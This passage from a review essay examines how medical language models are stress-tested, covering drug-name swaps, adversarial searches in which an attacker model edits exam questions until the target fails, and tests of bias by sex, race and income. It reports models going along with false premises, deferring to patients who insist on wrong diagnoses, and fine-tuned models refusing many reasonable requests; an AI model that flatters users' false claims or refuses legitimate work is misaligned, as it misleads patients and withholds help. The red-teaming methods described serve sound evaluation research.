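Models tested on cancer drugs were also better at matching brand and generic names than at using them. GPT-4o matched the names correctly at least 94% of the time. However, GPT-3.5 associated brand names more often with effectiveness (odds ratio 1.43) and a lack of side effects (1.76), although its tone was more positive about generic names. In 1,000 invented cases involving drug interactions, GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o detected fewer than 26% of the interactions, with no significant difference between brand and generic names. This lack of difference is weak evidence of stability, because a model that misses most interactions under either name gives few correct answers that a name change could make wrong.

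*When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with RABBITS, tested the gap more directly. It gave five models requests that treated a brand and its generic as different drugs, such as asking why acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol. The right response is to point out that they are the same drug. For 50 pairs of names, GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini went along with the false claim every time. Llama-3-8B did so 47 times, and Llama-3-70B refused 21 requests.

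The same group had already found that these models could match such names almost perfectly, so a lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain the result. Telling the models that they could refuse raised refusals to 32 of 50 for GPT-4 and 31 for GPT-4o. When the prompt also told them to recall the facts about the drugs first, both models refused 47 requests and correctly explained that the two names meant the same drug. The models didn't use this information without a reminder, and a user who knew to add one would probably not need to ask the question.

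Unlike a RABBITS swap, these requests contain a false claim, and models often defer to users' claims on other subjects too. The results therefore can't show how much of the problem is specific to drug names.

Chen and colleagues also trained GPT-4o mini and Llama-3-8B on 300 examples of such requests with suitable refusals. On 100 new requests about cancer drugs, GPT-4o mini's refusals rose from 12 to 100, and in 79 of these it gave the correct reason. Llama-3-8B's rose from 30 to 99. The paper says this didn't make the models refuse too much, but GPT-4o mini complied with only 15 of 20 reasonable requests and Llama-3-8B with 12. The test was small, but refusing a quarter or more of reasonable requests would be a serious drawback in a medical assistant.

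### Alternative names and drug interactions

For *ColdDDI*, a test of how well models predict interactions between drugs, Liang, Wu and colleagues (2026) replaced drug names with synonyms from a drug database. The paper doesn't describe these as brand names. They tested Llama-3.2-1B, a small model they had trained to predict whether two drugs interact, on 556 pairs of drugs.

When the prompt gave only the drugs' names, the model's answers before and after the swap agreed 73.0% of the time. Agreement was 84.6% for a separately trained version whose prompts also included facts about each drug, such as which enzymes process it. The swap shifted the probability of "yes" by an average of 23 percentage points without the facts and 12.5 with them.

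In the second version, changing a drug's name still changed about 15% of the answers, even though the supplied facts were identical. A model that used only those facts would have given the same answers every time. Liang and colleagues interpret the higher agreement in this version as evidence that its performance doesn't come from memorized names, but the higher agreement may partly reflect that a much smaller share of the prompt changed.

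Many of those answers may have been close to the threshold. The version with facts had an AUC of only 0.77 with the standard names and 0.75 with the synonyms, so it did not reliably identify which drugs interact. The small drop in AUC suggests that many of the flips canceled out.

### Which names models use in their own answers

Models' answers can also use brand or generic names. In *Curbside Chatbots*, Flathers, Noorily and colleagues (2026) gave 41 models 19 mental health cases, each written as if by a clinician, a caregiver or the patient. They searched the answers for three drugs and their best-known brands. The table shows how often a brand name appeared, with or without the generic name, in answers that mentioned the drug.

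| Drug (brand) | To clinicians | To caregivers | To patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sertraline (Zoloft) | 17% | 29% | 35% |
| Aripiprazole (Abilify) | 13% | 31% | 37% |
| Lisdexamfetamine (Vyvanse) | 67% | 85% | 85% |

When models mentioned lisdexamfetamine to caregivers and patients, a third of the answers used only the brand name, "Vyvanse". Flathers and colleagues warn that this effectively promotes one manufacturer's product. They can't tell whether the pattern comes from marketing in the training data or from models switching to everyday language for people without medical training.

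The clinician versions also used medical shorthand and always named the condition when there was one, while the patient versions were casual and often described only symptoms. The models may have been responding to the style of the message rather than to who was asking. Giving them a casual message from a clinician and a formal one from a patient would help to separate the two.

A brand name can help patients recognize a medicine, but they also need the generic name to notice that two boxes contain the same drug. Someone who takes Tylenol with a cold remedy containing acetaminophen can overdose without realizing it. Patients who see only "Vyvanse" in an answer will probably use that name in their next question, and most of the models in RABBITS were somewhat less accurate with brand names.

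## Adding misleading details and searching for edits that cause failure

A tester who replaces "ibuprofen" with "Advil" hopes the model's answer will stay the same. Other testers add details intended to lead the model to a wrong answer. The vignette at the start includes a mild example, a neighbour's remark blaming the man's stomach trouble on stress. The remark gives no medical evidence, so the man still needs emergency care.

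Some testers write a misleading edit in advance, apply it once to each case and count the failures. This gives an average-case result, measuring how often the model fails when a case contains that kind of detail. Others run a search, in which a program, usually another language model, tries one edit after another on the same case until the model under test gets it wrong. This gives a worst-case result by showing whether the model fails on any of the edits tried. The same model's failure rate can be many times higher under a search than with a fixed edit.

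### Why a search finds more failures

Suppose each edit has a 5% chance of making a model fail, and the attempts are independent. The chance that at least one of ten attempts works is

$$1-0.95^{10}\approx 0.40$$

A single fixed edit would give a failure rate of 5%, and a search allowed ten attempts would give 40%, although the model is equally reliable in both tests. Reading the 40% as the risk to an ordinary patient would overstate that risk eightfold.

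If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of making the model fail, ten attempts would cause a failure in about 40% of cases. Attempts on the same case are rarely independent, though. If a model fails every time on 5% of cases and never on the rest, ten attempts still give 5%. A search that learns from each unsuccessful attempt can exceed 40%. Readers therefore can't convert between single-attempt and search failure rates unless the tester reports how many attempts the search made and how often the first one caused a failure.

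Some edits also succeed by chance. A model that samples its answers at random will sometimes get a question wrong regardless of the edit, and the search stops when that happens. Rerunning each successful edit several times shows whether it still causes the model to fail.

Worst-case results are still useful. A model with millions of users will eventually receive even unusual combinations of details, and developers who know which details cause failures can look for the reason.

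### How MedFuzz searches

Ness, Matton and colleagues (2024), in *MedFuzz*, borrowed their method from software testers, who "fuzz" a program by feeding it unexpected input until it breaks. They used GPT-4 as the attacker on 1,181 MedQA questions. The search runs as follows:

1. The target model answers the original question. If it gets the question wrong, the search moves on to the next one.
2. The attacker receives the question, the right answer, the target's reasoning and the target's confidence in each option on a scale from 1 to 5.
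3. The attacker writes a plan and then an edit that adds details about the patient, such as income, habits or country of origin.
4. The target answers the edited question in a new session, with no memory of earlier versions.
5. If the target is still right, the attacker analyzes why the edit failed and tries again, up to five attempts in all.

The confidence scores guide the search. If an edit raises the target's confidence in a wrong option from 1 to 3, the attacker can build on it even though the answer hasn't changed yet.

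The attacker's instructions were to appeal only to stereotypes and misconceptions, without giving real evidence for a wrong option or changing the right answer. In one successful attack, the patient was a six-year-old boy with jaundice, anemia, severe bone pain and clumps of elongated, curved blood cells. GPT-3.5 correctly chose sickle cell disease. It switched to HbC, a different blood disorder, after the attacker added that the family was poor, that the parents trusted herbal remedies and came from a region where HbC was more common, and that a sibling had alpha-thalassemia, another inherited blood disorder.

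The parents' origin and the sibling's illness are real evidence because these disorders run in families, and Ness and colleagues acknowledge that such details make the wrong options more likely. The curved cells still point to sickle cell disease, so the right answer probably hasn't changed, but the question has become harder for reasons unrelated to stereotypes. The question also refers to a picture of a further blood test, which a text-only model can't see.

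GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet withstood the attacks fairly well. After five attempts per question, both models still scored comparably to the human average of 76.6%, and each attempt lowered their accuracy less than the one before.

### Testing whether an attack worked by chance

To check individual attacks, Ness and colleagues had GPT-4 write 30 control edits for each. A control keeps the length and sentence structure of the attack but changes its content. In the sickle cell case, for example, one control made the parents "researchers in a region where malaria is more prevalent" and the boy's hospital visits rare instead of frequent. The team then estimated the probability of a right answer for the original question ($\hat p_0$), the attack ($\hat p_a$) and each control ($\hat p_{c,i}$), and calculated

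$$p=\frac{\text{number of controls with } |\hat p_{c,i}-\hat p_0|\ \ge\ |\hat p_a-\hat p_0|}{30}$$

A low value means that few edits of the same shape moved the target as much as the attack did. The controls serve much the same purpose as the matched paraphrases in the later paper *Compared to What?*.

Physicians on the team picked four attacks on GPT-3.5 for this test. Only the sickle cell attack passed the usual significance threshold, because none of its 30 controls had as large an effect. The next lowest p-value was 0.1. A Bonferroni correction for four tests would require a p-value below 0.0125, and 30 controls are too few to establish one that low, because they give p-values only in steps of 0.033.

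The comparison also favors the attack. The attacker wrote its edit after studying the target's reasoning, and the researchers chose the most interesting successes from many. GPT-4 wrote the controls without that feedback. A stricter control would run a second search with the same number of attempts, limited to harmless details.

These results also weaken Ness and colleagues' conclusion that the models' explanations hide the true reason for their answers. After successful attacks on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, 10–20% of explanations mentioned none of the added details, and most left out at least one. The conclusion assumes that the added details caused the answers to change, but for most of the attacks tested, the evidence that the details' content mattered was weak.

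### Searching for descriptions that widen accuracy gaps

Xiao and colleagues applied the same idea to bias. They built the AMQA dataset by revising descriptions of patients' backgrounds until GPT-4o mini's answer changed. The table compares accuracy gaps on AMQA with those on an older dataset built with one fixed swap.

| Gap in accuracy | Model | Fixed swap | Searched descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
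| Men and women | GPT-4 Turbo | 0.50 points | 16.85 points |
| Men and women | GPT-4o | 1.50 | 14.11 |
| White and Black patients | GPT-4 Turbo | 1.07 | 20.10 |
| White and Black patients | GPT-4o | 4.23 | 18.73 |

Repeated attempts explain little of this difference. The search allowed only three versions of each description, and Xiao and colleagues kept the final version whether or not it had worked. They also searched with one model and tested others, so there was no particular reason for an edit that worked on GPT-4o mini by luck to work on GPT-4 Turbo. They chose a mid-strength model for the search because edits that mislead a very strong model would be rare and would probably mislead every model, which would make the models hard to rank.

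The extra background information in the descriptions is a more likely explanation. GPT-4.1 was the least affected of the five models in the main test, but it was still over 10 points more accurate for the groups that Xiao and colleagues call privileged. The most affected model had a gap of over 28 points.

These gaps would be easier to interpret if the search were also run in the opposite direction, using descriptions written to make models do worse with white, male or wealthy patients. Equally large gaps would mean that the models are sensitive to background details in general, while smaller gaps would make the case for bias against the other groups much stronger.

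### Where the 94% figure comes from

*Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (Pan, Jian and colleagues, 2025) reports a much higher failure rate in its abstract, with 94% of previously correct answers failing under "dynamic robustness testing". MCML, a machine learning center in Munich where several of the researchers work, called high scores on medical exams "an illusion" in its summary of the study (2026).

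The 94% isn't a share of all questions or of all edits. For each of 16 models, the team took 100 MedQA questions that the model had answered correctly. OpenAI's o3 then directed the attack. It chose among six kinds of edit, alone or in combination, for up to five rounds, and stopped at the first wrong answer. A question counted as a failure if any round succeeded, and the median model failed on 94 of its 100 questions. If the rounds were independent, a failure rate of 43% in each would be enough to produce that result:

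$$1-0.57^{5}\approx 0.94$$

The most resistant model, OpenAI's o4-mini, failed on 69% of its questions, which corresponds to about 21% per round.

Part of the failure rate came from a change to the instructions. Every attack replaced "only one option can be correct" with "more than one option can be correct". This change alone lowered the scores of Llama 4 Scout, MedGemma and Gemma 3 by over 35%, so these three models would probably have failed on more than a third of their 100 questions without any misleading details.

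The six edits also differ in whether they preserve the right answer.

| Edit | What it does | Right answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Distracting story | Adds an irrelevant detail, such as the illness of a relative or pet | The same |
| Misleading hints | Adds three sentences that favor a wrong option | The same |
| More options | Adds plausible wrong options, for eight or nine in total | The same |
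| Negated answer | Replaces the right option with "None of the options are correct" | The new option |
| Inverted question | Asks, for example, which drug is *not* the best choice | All the other options |
| Impossible number | Changes a value, such as body temperature to 48°C, and adds an option saying that the text contains false information | The new option |

The first three are invariance tests and the last three are directional tests. In the last two tests, a model that repeats its original answer is wrong. The 94% figure may therefore include cases where the model should have changed its answer but didn't, so it is inaccurate to describe it as the share of correct answers that the attacks overturned.

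Inverting the question caused the most failures, at an average rate of 60%. A question with four options then has three right answers, and a model that names only one or two of them fails. Pan and colleagues take these failures as a sign that models match patterns instead of reasoning, but they could also come from training on exam questions that nearly always have one answer. The researchers rate this edit, the negated answer and the longer list of options as unlikely to occur in real care, and describe them as tests of a model's capacity.

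Errors in the edits matter more in a search than in a fixed test. Two physicians who checked samples of the edited questions judged 96–97% of the inverted questions and impossible numbers valid, but only 86% of the longer option lists. If 14 of 100 edits were faulty and always counted against the model, and the model truly failed on 10% of the other 86, the faulty edits would account for 14 of about 23 failures, or roughly 60%. A search that tries several edits and keeps whichever one produces a failure will therefore tend to pick the faulty ones.

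Pan and colleagues' second test avoids some of these problems. It used 192 open-ended cases from HealthBench, a set of health conversations that physicians helped OpenAI build and grade. The attacker picked something the model had done right, such as sending the patient to the emergency department, and rewrote the prompt once to make the model stop doing it. The six best models failed in 76% of cases on average. This is better evidence of a weakness than the 94%, because the attacker had only one attempt and the physicians judged 92–97% of the rewritten prompts valid. But the attacker still chose its target after seeing the model's first reply. Testing harmless rewrites of the same prompts would show how often a model drops a recommendation without an attack.

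The team's fairness tests suggest that a misleading sentence changes a model's recommendations far more often than a demographic label does. In 415 short cases, adding one sentence that appealed to a senior doctor's opinion, a recent case or a similar influence changed 81.1% of recommendations. The most promising demographic label that o3 could choose changed 24.0%, and changes to the patient's language or emotional tone had about the same effect as the label. The cases deliberately gave little clinical detail, and the researchers compared each answer with the model's own first answer rather than an answer key, so a changed recommendation wasn't necessarily an error.

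Given these four rates, about 92% of cases would change under at least one kind of edit if the four kinds worked independently. The actual average was 87%, which suggests that the same cases tended to change repeatedly.

### Removing the right answer

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, replaced the correct option with "none of the other answers", a single fixed edit of the kind that Pan's team used in its search. A model that has learned to associate a familiar case with its answer can no longer find that answer, and has to reject all the other options.

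The edit deliberately changes the right answer, and it works only if the other options are clearly wrong. Many exam questions ask for the "most likely" diagnosis or the "best" next step, so once the edit removes the best option, the second best may be a reasonable choice. A clinician therefore needs to check each edited question.

An error on a valid question could mean that the model relied on a memorized answer or that it avoids "none" options in general. One way to distinguish these explanations would be to replace a *wrong* option with "none of the other answers", which leaves the right answer available, and compare how often the model chooses the "none" option in each version.

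### When patients contradict the evidence

Patients also mislead doctors without meaning to. Shen, Wu and Yu (2026), in *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, tested this with fixed edits. In one part of their framework, AI-MASLD, seven models judged 40 cases, each in a clean version and a version where the patient's account conflicted with the clinical findings. For example, a patient denied drinking although blood tests pointed to alcohol-related liver damage.

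The main measure is the percentage of initially correct judgments that a model then reversed, though the full counts are more informative. GPT-5 reversed 27%, DeepSeek 6% and a medically fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters 50%.

| Model | Right at first | Became wrong | Became right | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 33 of 40 | 9 | 5 | 29 of 40 |
| DeepSeek | 34 | 2 | 6 | 38 |
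| Gemini 3 Pro | 39 | 4 | 0 | 35 |
| Qwen3-Max | 40 | 6 | 0 | 34 |
| Qwen3-32B, compressed | 38 | 2 | 1 | 37 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33 | 9 | 2 | 26 |
| Qwen3-8B, medically fine-tuned | 28 | 14 | 6 | 20 |

DeepSeek got more cases right after the edit than before. GPT-5 got nine cases wrong that it had previously got right, and five right that it had previously got wrong. This net loss of four cases is not statistically significant (exact McNemar test, p = 0.42), so the edit may not have lowered GPT-5's accuracy. GPT-5 did reverse significantly more judgments than DeepSeek (p = 0.039). Shen and colleagues suggest that training for agreeableness made GPT-5 defer to patients, but they didn't test this.

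The fine-tuned model did worse than the original both before and after the edit, but its net loss was similar, at eight cases compared with the original's seven. Shen and colleagues report a p-value of 0.00049 for the fine-tuned model's reversals and say that this rules out chance. That value matches a comparison with DeepSeek, in which the fine-tuned model failed on 12 cases where DeepSeek stayed right. Comparing the 14 cases the fine-tuned model lost after the edit with the six it gained gives a p-value of 0.12.

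The published examples also raise doubts about whether the edits preserved the right answer. In the contradiction example, the clean version already contains the patient's false claim that their diabetes is well controlled. It also describes the blurred vision and itching as suspected complications. The edited version drops these interpretations and puts everything into casual speech, so the model has to infer more. In an example from the demographic test, a 45-year-old male engineer becomes a 68-year-old female cleaner who also has itchy feet and wants them looked at first.

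### Insisting on a wrong diagnosis

A newer study, *The Patient Is Always Right?* (Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues, 2026), keeps the medical facts fixed more carefully. It gave nine models 1,391 cases. After each model's first diagnosis, a simulated patient insisted for three turns on having a particular disease but added no symptoms. Models face similar pressure from the false claims that Tylenol and acetaminophen are different drugs, and from a relative's reassurance in the ChatGPT Health test covered later.

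On average, the models ended 23.2% of conversations with the patient's wrong diagnosis as their leading one, and 32.1% when that diagnosis was a plausible alternative. Gemma 3 27B accepted an invented disease half the time. Of two models from current free consumer chatbots, Claude Sonnet 5 never accepted one, and GPT-5.6 Luna did so in 2.8% of conversations.

In one control condition, the patient expressed mild doubt without naming a disease. This doubt changed the leading diagnosis more often than most of the arguments for a specific disease did. Much of the effect therefore comes from disagreement rather than from the misleading diagnosis. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of conversations in which the patient argued for a plausible alternative, but adopted the patient's suggestion in only 15.7%.

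Switching to an invented disease is always wrong, but other changes in diagnosis weren't always mistakes. Nearly two-thirds of the cases came from a difficult set on which models' first diagnoses are often wrong, and an uncertain doctor might also reconsider when a patient objects.

Medical fine-tuning helped here. MedGemma changed its leading diagnosis in 48.3% of conversations about a plausible alternative, compared with 79.2% for Gemma 3, the general-purpose model that shares its base. Shen and colleagues found the opposite with a much smaller model and different training data, so there is no good reason to expect medical training in general to make a model more or less steady.

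### A compressed model that looked stable

The compressed model in Shen and colleagues' study stores its parameters with less precision so that it can run on cheaper hardware. It reversed only two of 38 correct judgments about contradictions, the lowest rate in the table. Shen and colleagues argue that this stability is false, because the model extracted too little information to notice that anything had changed. They measured extraction with

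$$\text{score}=\frac{\text{recall}\times\text{purity}}{\log_{10}(\text{tokens}+1)}$$

where recall is the share of the important facts that the model reported, purity is the share of its reported facts that were correct, and the bottom line penalizes long replies. When the researchers padded cases with irrelevant details, the compressed model scored 1.06 and GPT-5 scored 4.98. (The formula can't give more than about 0.5 for a 100-token reply, so the published scores must include some further scaling.)

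A model can report most of the facts and still score low. On the clean cases, the compressed model reported 93% of the facts, about the same as the other models, but its score of 2.67 was only about half of GPT-5's. The difference must have come from extra incorrect facts, longer replies or both. Its score fell further on the padded cases, which could be due to the same causes or to lower recall.

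The model's judgments also contradict the explanation, because a model that had failed to take in the case could hardly have been right on 37 of the 40 contradiction cases after the edit. That was more than GPT-5 and second only to DeepSeek. The study also doesn't show what compression did, because it compares the compressed Qwen3-32B with Qwen3-Max, a different model. The general warning is still sound, since a low flip rate means little unless the model is also accurate.

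### False information and missing information

*MedDialBench* (Luo, Jiang and Wu, 2026) compared simulated patients who invent information with those who hide it. Claude Opus 4.5 played the patient in 85 cases, and five other models played the doctor, with up to 20 turns to ask questions before giving a diagnosis. A written script told the patient what to invent or hide in each case. The scripts were meant to mislead the doctor, but they count as fixed edits because they didn't adapt to the doctor's mistakes from one attempt to the next.

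| Doctor | Cooperative patient | Withholds facts | Fabricates | Does both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.6% | 76.5% | 60.0% | 52.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.4% | 74.1% | 63.5% | 47.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 68.2% | 55.3% | 29.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 74.1% | 62.4% | 54.1% | 38.8% |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 69.4% | 63.5% | 49.4% | 32.9% |
| Average | 78.8% | 68.9% | 56.5% | 40.2% |

Fabrication lowered accuracy by 22.4 points on average and withholding by 9.9. Fabrication was also the only single behavior that significantly lowered accuracy in all five models. However, these were the extreme versions of each behavior, and they may not have been equally severe. The milder versions lowered accuracy by almost the same amount, 3.1 points for patients who occasionally contradicted themselves and 2.8 for reluctant ones.

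The two behaviors did more damage together than separately. If each had cut accuracy by the same proportion whether or not the other was present, the expected accuracy for a patient who did both would be

$$\frac{68.9\times 56.5}{78.8}\approx 49.4\%$$

but the actual figure was 40.2%. In one case, a patient had vertigo that came on after a change of head position and lasted three minutes. All five models diagnosed it correctly when the patient only fabricated or only withheld. When the patient claimed that the attack had lasted 10 to 15 minutes and also hid what had triggered it, four of the five diagnosed a brief interruption of blood flow to the brain.

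Luo and colleagues conclude that better questioning can recover withheld facts but can't correct false ones. The scripts let patients reveal hidden facts if the doctor asked directly, explained why it mattered and reassured them. But longer interviews didn't reliably protect accuracy. DeepSeek's interviews were the longest, at about 18 turns with a cooperative patient, and its accuracy fell 11.7 points when patients withheld facts. Claude's were the shortest, at about nine turns, and its accuracy fell 9.4 points. Questions could also expose a false story, as with one patient who had a dangerous reaction to the drug haloperidol but invented a headache and neck pain that suggested meningitis. Claude asked about medicines and made the right diagnosis, while Gemini and GPT-5.4 never asked.

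The answer key accepts only the patient's true illness, even when the patient has hidden the evidence for it. One patient with hemophilia concealed bruising, swollen joints and a family history of the disease, and the models diagnosed bleeding after a tooth extraction. Luo and colleagues call this the correct reading of an incomplete picture. Fabrication raises the same problem, because a doctor who hears about fever, headache and neck pain has to consider meningitis urgently, whatever the cause turns out to be. No physicians interviewed the same simulated patients, so it isn't clear how much of the 22-point loss a good doctor would have avoided.

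## When the answer should change

Every invariance test assumes that the edited fact doesn't affect the right answer. For a patient's sex, race or income, that assumption is sometimes wrong, and clinicians don't always agree on when. A tester who misjudges this will mistake sound medical reasoning for bias or miss real bias.

### Same findings, same care

The main argument for invariance is the unequal care that results when people depart from it. In an emergency department study that Young and Matthews cite, women had pain scores similar to men's but were less likely to get any painkiller (60% against 67%) or an opioid (45% against 56%). A model trained on such records could learn that women need less pain relief, when the records show only that they received less. In EQUITRIAGE, Young and Matthews describe a US algorithm that made a similar mistake by using past spending on care as a measure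 of illness, and so underestimated the needs of Black patients.

Invariance is also the correct rule whenever the findings already contain everything the attribute could add. For a disease $D$, findings $F$ and sex $S$, this means

$$P(D \mid F, S) = P(D \mid F)$$

An X-ray of a broken wrist settles the diagnosis no matter who the patient is, but symptoms alone rarely do. Many diseases are more common in one sex or age group, so a doctor who ignores the patient's sex or age loses information.

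Chest pain is a good example. Suppose that 10% of 50-year-old men who arrive with chest pain are having a heart attack, and 5% of women. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) Suppose also that pain spreading to the left arm is three times as common in heart attacks as in other chest pain, for both sexes. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds before the finding by that ratio:

$$\text{men: } \frac{1}{9}\times 3=\frac{1}{3}\ \ (25\%), \qquad \text{women: } \frac{1}{19}\times 3=\frac{3}{19}\ \ (14\%)$$

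A model that estimates the probability of a heart attack should therefore give different answers for the two patients. Whether they need different care depends on the threshold for acting. If missing a heart attack does 49 times as much harm as urgently examining a healthy patient, an urgent examination is worthwhile whenever the probability is above 2%, and both patients are far above that. Sex would change only a decision with a threshold between 14% and 25%, such as whether to do a riskier test. Strong evidence also makes sex matter less. After a blood result that is 100 times as common in patients with heart attacks as in those without, the probabilities would be 97% and 94%.

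Men's higher risk of heart disease is therefore a poor justification for DeepSeek's less urgent ratings of women with chest pain in EQUITRIAGE. Women may even need a lower threshold for urgent care, because a missed heart attack may be more dangerous for them. Young and Matthews cite a study in which women under 50 hospitalized with a heart attack died in the hospital more than twice as often as men of the same age.

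The recorded rates can be biased. If 10% of both men and women were having heart attacks but doctors missed half of those in women, the records would show the 10% and 5% in the example. A model that learned those rates would help perpetuate the bias.

In *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning*, Tsintsiper, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested four models on 50 clinician-written cases in which the researchers judged that sex had no bearing on the initial diagnosis. Each model listed the five most likely diagnoses for a male and a female version of each case. At a medium temperature, the two lists contained different diagnoses in 58% to 78% of cases, depending on the model.

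Tsintsiper and colleagues call this difference sex bias, but they didn't compare two sets of answers to the same version of a case. The lists overlapped less at higher temperatures, so part of the difference is probably random. The same first steps can also be right for both sexes even when the fourth or fifth most likely disease legitimately differs.

### Pain relief

Bayes' rule gives no comparable reason to vary pain relief by race. Once a doctor has diagnosed a broken thigh bone, they need to know how much it hurts. The patient's report and behavior are much better evidence of that than any group average. The right dose can depend on age, weight, kidney function and other medicines, but the doctor can check each of those directly.

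The beliefs about groups that people bring to this decision are also often false. Young and Matthews cite a study in which half of the white medical students and residents sampled endorsed false claims about biological differences between Black and white people. Those who did rated a Black patient's pain lower.

A model can pass this invariance test and still give poor answers for every group. The pain study by Young and Matthews found little evidence of racial bias, but the share of answers that gave the white male reference patient the high opioid dose ranged from 6% to 93%, depending on the model and its settings. The clinical expert chose the low dose in all 50 Q-Pain cases.

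### Race and kidney function

Race can be a reason to test for a disease such as sickle cell, although it is a crude guide to ancestry and a poor reason to rule a disease out. Once the test result is known, race adds little information.

Doctors used to adjust estimates of kidney function for race but later stopped. They base these estimates on the blood level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle that healthy kidneys remove. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026) recounts that a widely used equation raised the estimate by 21% for Black patients, on the grounds that they have more muscle on average. A later equation raised it by 16%.

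In the US, doctors may refer patients for a transplant when the estimate falls below 20 (in milliliters per minute, scaled to body size). A Black patient with an unadjusted estimate of 18 would get

$$18\times 1.16\approx 20.9$$

and would have to wait, while a white patient of the same age and sex with the same blood result would qualify. *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient* estimated that Black patients would reach the threshold a median of 1.9 years sooner without the adjustment.

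In 2021, a task force of two US kidney organizations recommended a new equation for estimating kidney function without race. It had compared 26 approaches, according to *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation*. The paper also describes concerns about how the race adjustment applied to multiracial patients. The US transplant network required race-neutral estimates from July 2022 and later let Black patients reclaim lost waiting time. At the Chicago center that Obayemi and colleagues studied, 109 of 274 eligible patients gained an average of 2.7 years of waiting time. Another 104 gained none because the hospital had no qualifying blood results for them.

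Dropping race from kidney function equations may have made some estimates less accurate. Williams (2023), in *Retaining Race in Chronic Kidney Disease Diagnosis and Treatment*, argues that the old equations led to the same treatment for Black and non-Black patients with the same directly measured kidney function. *Bias and Accuracy of Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimating Equations in the US* reviews two studies with different results. One found that a race-free creatinine equation still had a modest bias, and the other found larger errors without race. But when doctors estimated kidney function from cystatin C, another substance in the blood, accuracy didn't depend on race, so a better measurement could replace race in the estimate.

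An answer key can therefore go out of date. A model that adds 16% to a Black patient's estimated kidney function is using a former standard, and swapping the patient's race would now reveal the error. Swapping the patient's sex should still change the answer, because the 2021 equation includes sex. For a 60-year-old with a creatinine level of 1.2 milligrams per deciliter, the equation gives about 69 for a man and 52 for a woman. An estimate that stays below 60 for three months counts as chronic kidney disease, so by that criterion only the woman might have it.

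Models have also repeated racial claims that never had good evidence behind them. Omiye and colleagues (2023) asked four commercial models nine questions about such claims, five times each. *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* (Akhras, Antaki and colleagues, 2026) lists skin thickness, pain thresholds and brain size among the topics. Young and Matthews report that every model repeated some debunked claims and that answers to the same question varied between runs. If a model makes a false claim in one run out of five, a tester who asks only once will miss it 80% of the time.

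### Income, insurance and housing

A patient's circumstances can justify changing the care plan. Someone without a refrigerator may need a different way to store insulin, and someone without insurance may need a cheaper drug. A patient who sleeps outdoors may need a hospital bed after a procedure that others could recover from at home.

A patient's circumstances should not change what the doctor thinks is wrong or how urgent it is, unless they affect the risk of disease, as crowded shelters do for tuberculosis. The man with black stools in the first section's vignette needs emergency care whether or not he has insurance. Testers should therefore score the diagnosis, the urgency and the plan separately, and allow only the plan to vary freely.

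A changed plan isn't always a good one. A patient with little money benefits from a cheaper drug that works as well, but not from missing a scan they need. The models in Omar's study recommended more scans for patients with high incomes, with no obvious medical purpose. Testers could ask clinicians whether the changed plan gives the patient an equally good chance of recovery.

### What palliative care physicians expected

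Akhras and colleagues asked three palliative care physicians when answers should differ. They wrote 84 pairs of short questions that changed the patient's ethnicity, age, diagnosis or a combination of these, and gave them to GPT-4o in July 2024. One pair asked whether to prescribe opioids to a dying patient in a lot of pain, who was 30 in one version and 90 in the other.

In 91% of their ratings, the physicians said that the two answers should not differ. All three said so for 67 of the 84 pairs (80%), but chance alone could have produced nearly that much agreement. If each physician had picked a random 91% of pairs, all three would have agreed on about

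$$0.91^3\approx 75\%$$

of them. A measure of agreement that corrects for chance was accordingly very low (κ = 0.15, where 1 is perfect agreement). The physicians agreed that exceptions were rare, but not on which pairs were exceptions. The published figures imply that a majority wanted different answers for at most six pairs.

The wording of the questions may have contributed to the disagreement. Both the 30-year-old and the 90-year-old should get opioids, but the older patient would usually start on a lower dose. Physicians might disagree about whether those are different answers. Changing the diagnosis from cancer to kidney disease can also affect which opioid is safe.

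A test that counted only yes-or-no answers would have missed some of the bias that the physicians found. GPT-4o recommended opioids for both a white and a Hispanic patient. For the white patient, it also discussed dosing and side effects such as constipation. For the Hispanic patient, it discussed cultural factors and fears of addiction, which all three physicians judged to be stereotyping. The physicians agreed less often overall. At least one reported bias in 57% of pairs, but a majority did so in only 15%.

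### Whether a tester can swap race at all

The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann argued in 2019 that race consists largely of how a society treats people, which affects where they live, which illnesses they develop and how doctors write about them. On this view, a person's race couldn't change while the rest of their life stayed the same, so a Black patient with exactly the history of a particular white patient may not be a meaningful comparison. Deciding whether a difference is discrimination also takes a moral judgment about how people ought to be treated, which no experiment can supply.

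One reply is that the test measures only the model's response to a label, so the tester knows which words changed and doesn't have to imagine a different life for the patient. In *Compared to What?*, Yang and colleagues accept that a one-word swap can be a well-defined treatment in this sense, although what the word conveys to the model remains unclear. They also say their method measures how sensitive a model is to an attribute, not whether that sensitivity is appropriate.

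The reply works for a limited claim. If adding the word "Black" makes a model withhold pain relief for a broken leg, the model is faulty, regardless of what race is. But a model that ignores the label may still treat real Black patients worse because of other things in their notes, as Adam and colleagues' word-counting model did. The kidney equations support Kohler-Hausmann's second point. They used a racial label by design, and comparing their outputs for Black and white patients could not have shown whether they should.

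### When a model ignores real differences

A model can also fail by treating groups identically when they differ. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks and found that 32 rewarded models for ignoring group differences. They wrote 16,000 questions to test whether models recognize such differences when they matter. Half have an answer that depends on the group, such as who was subject to the US military draft, and the other half test cases where the groups should be treated alike.

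Their first score, difference awareness, is the share of the first half in which the model picks the right group. The second, contextual awareness, checks that the model doesn't see differences everywhere. If $A$ is the number of right answers in the first half and $W$ is the number of times the model wrongly singles out a group in the second half, then

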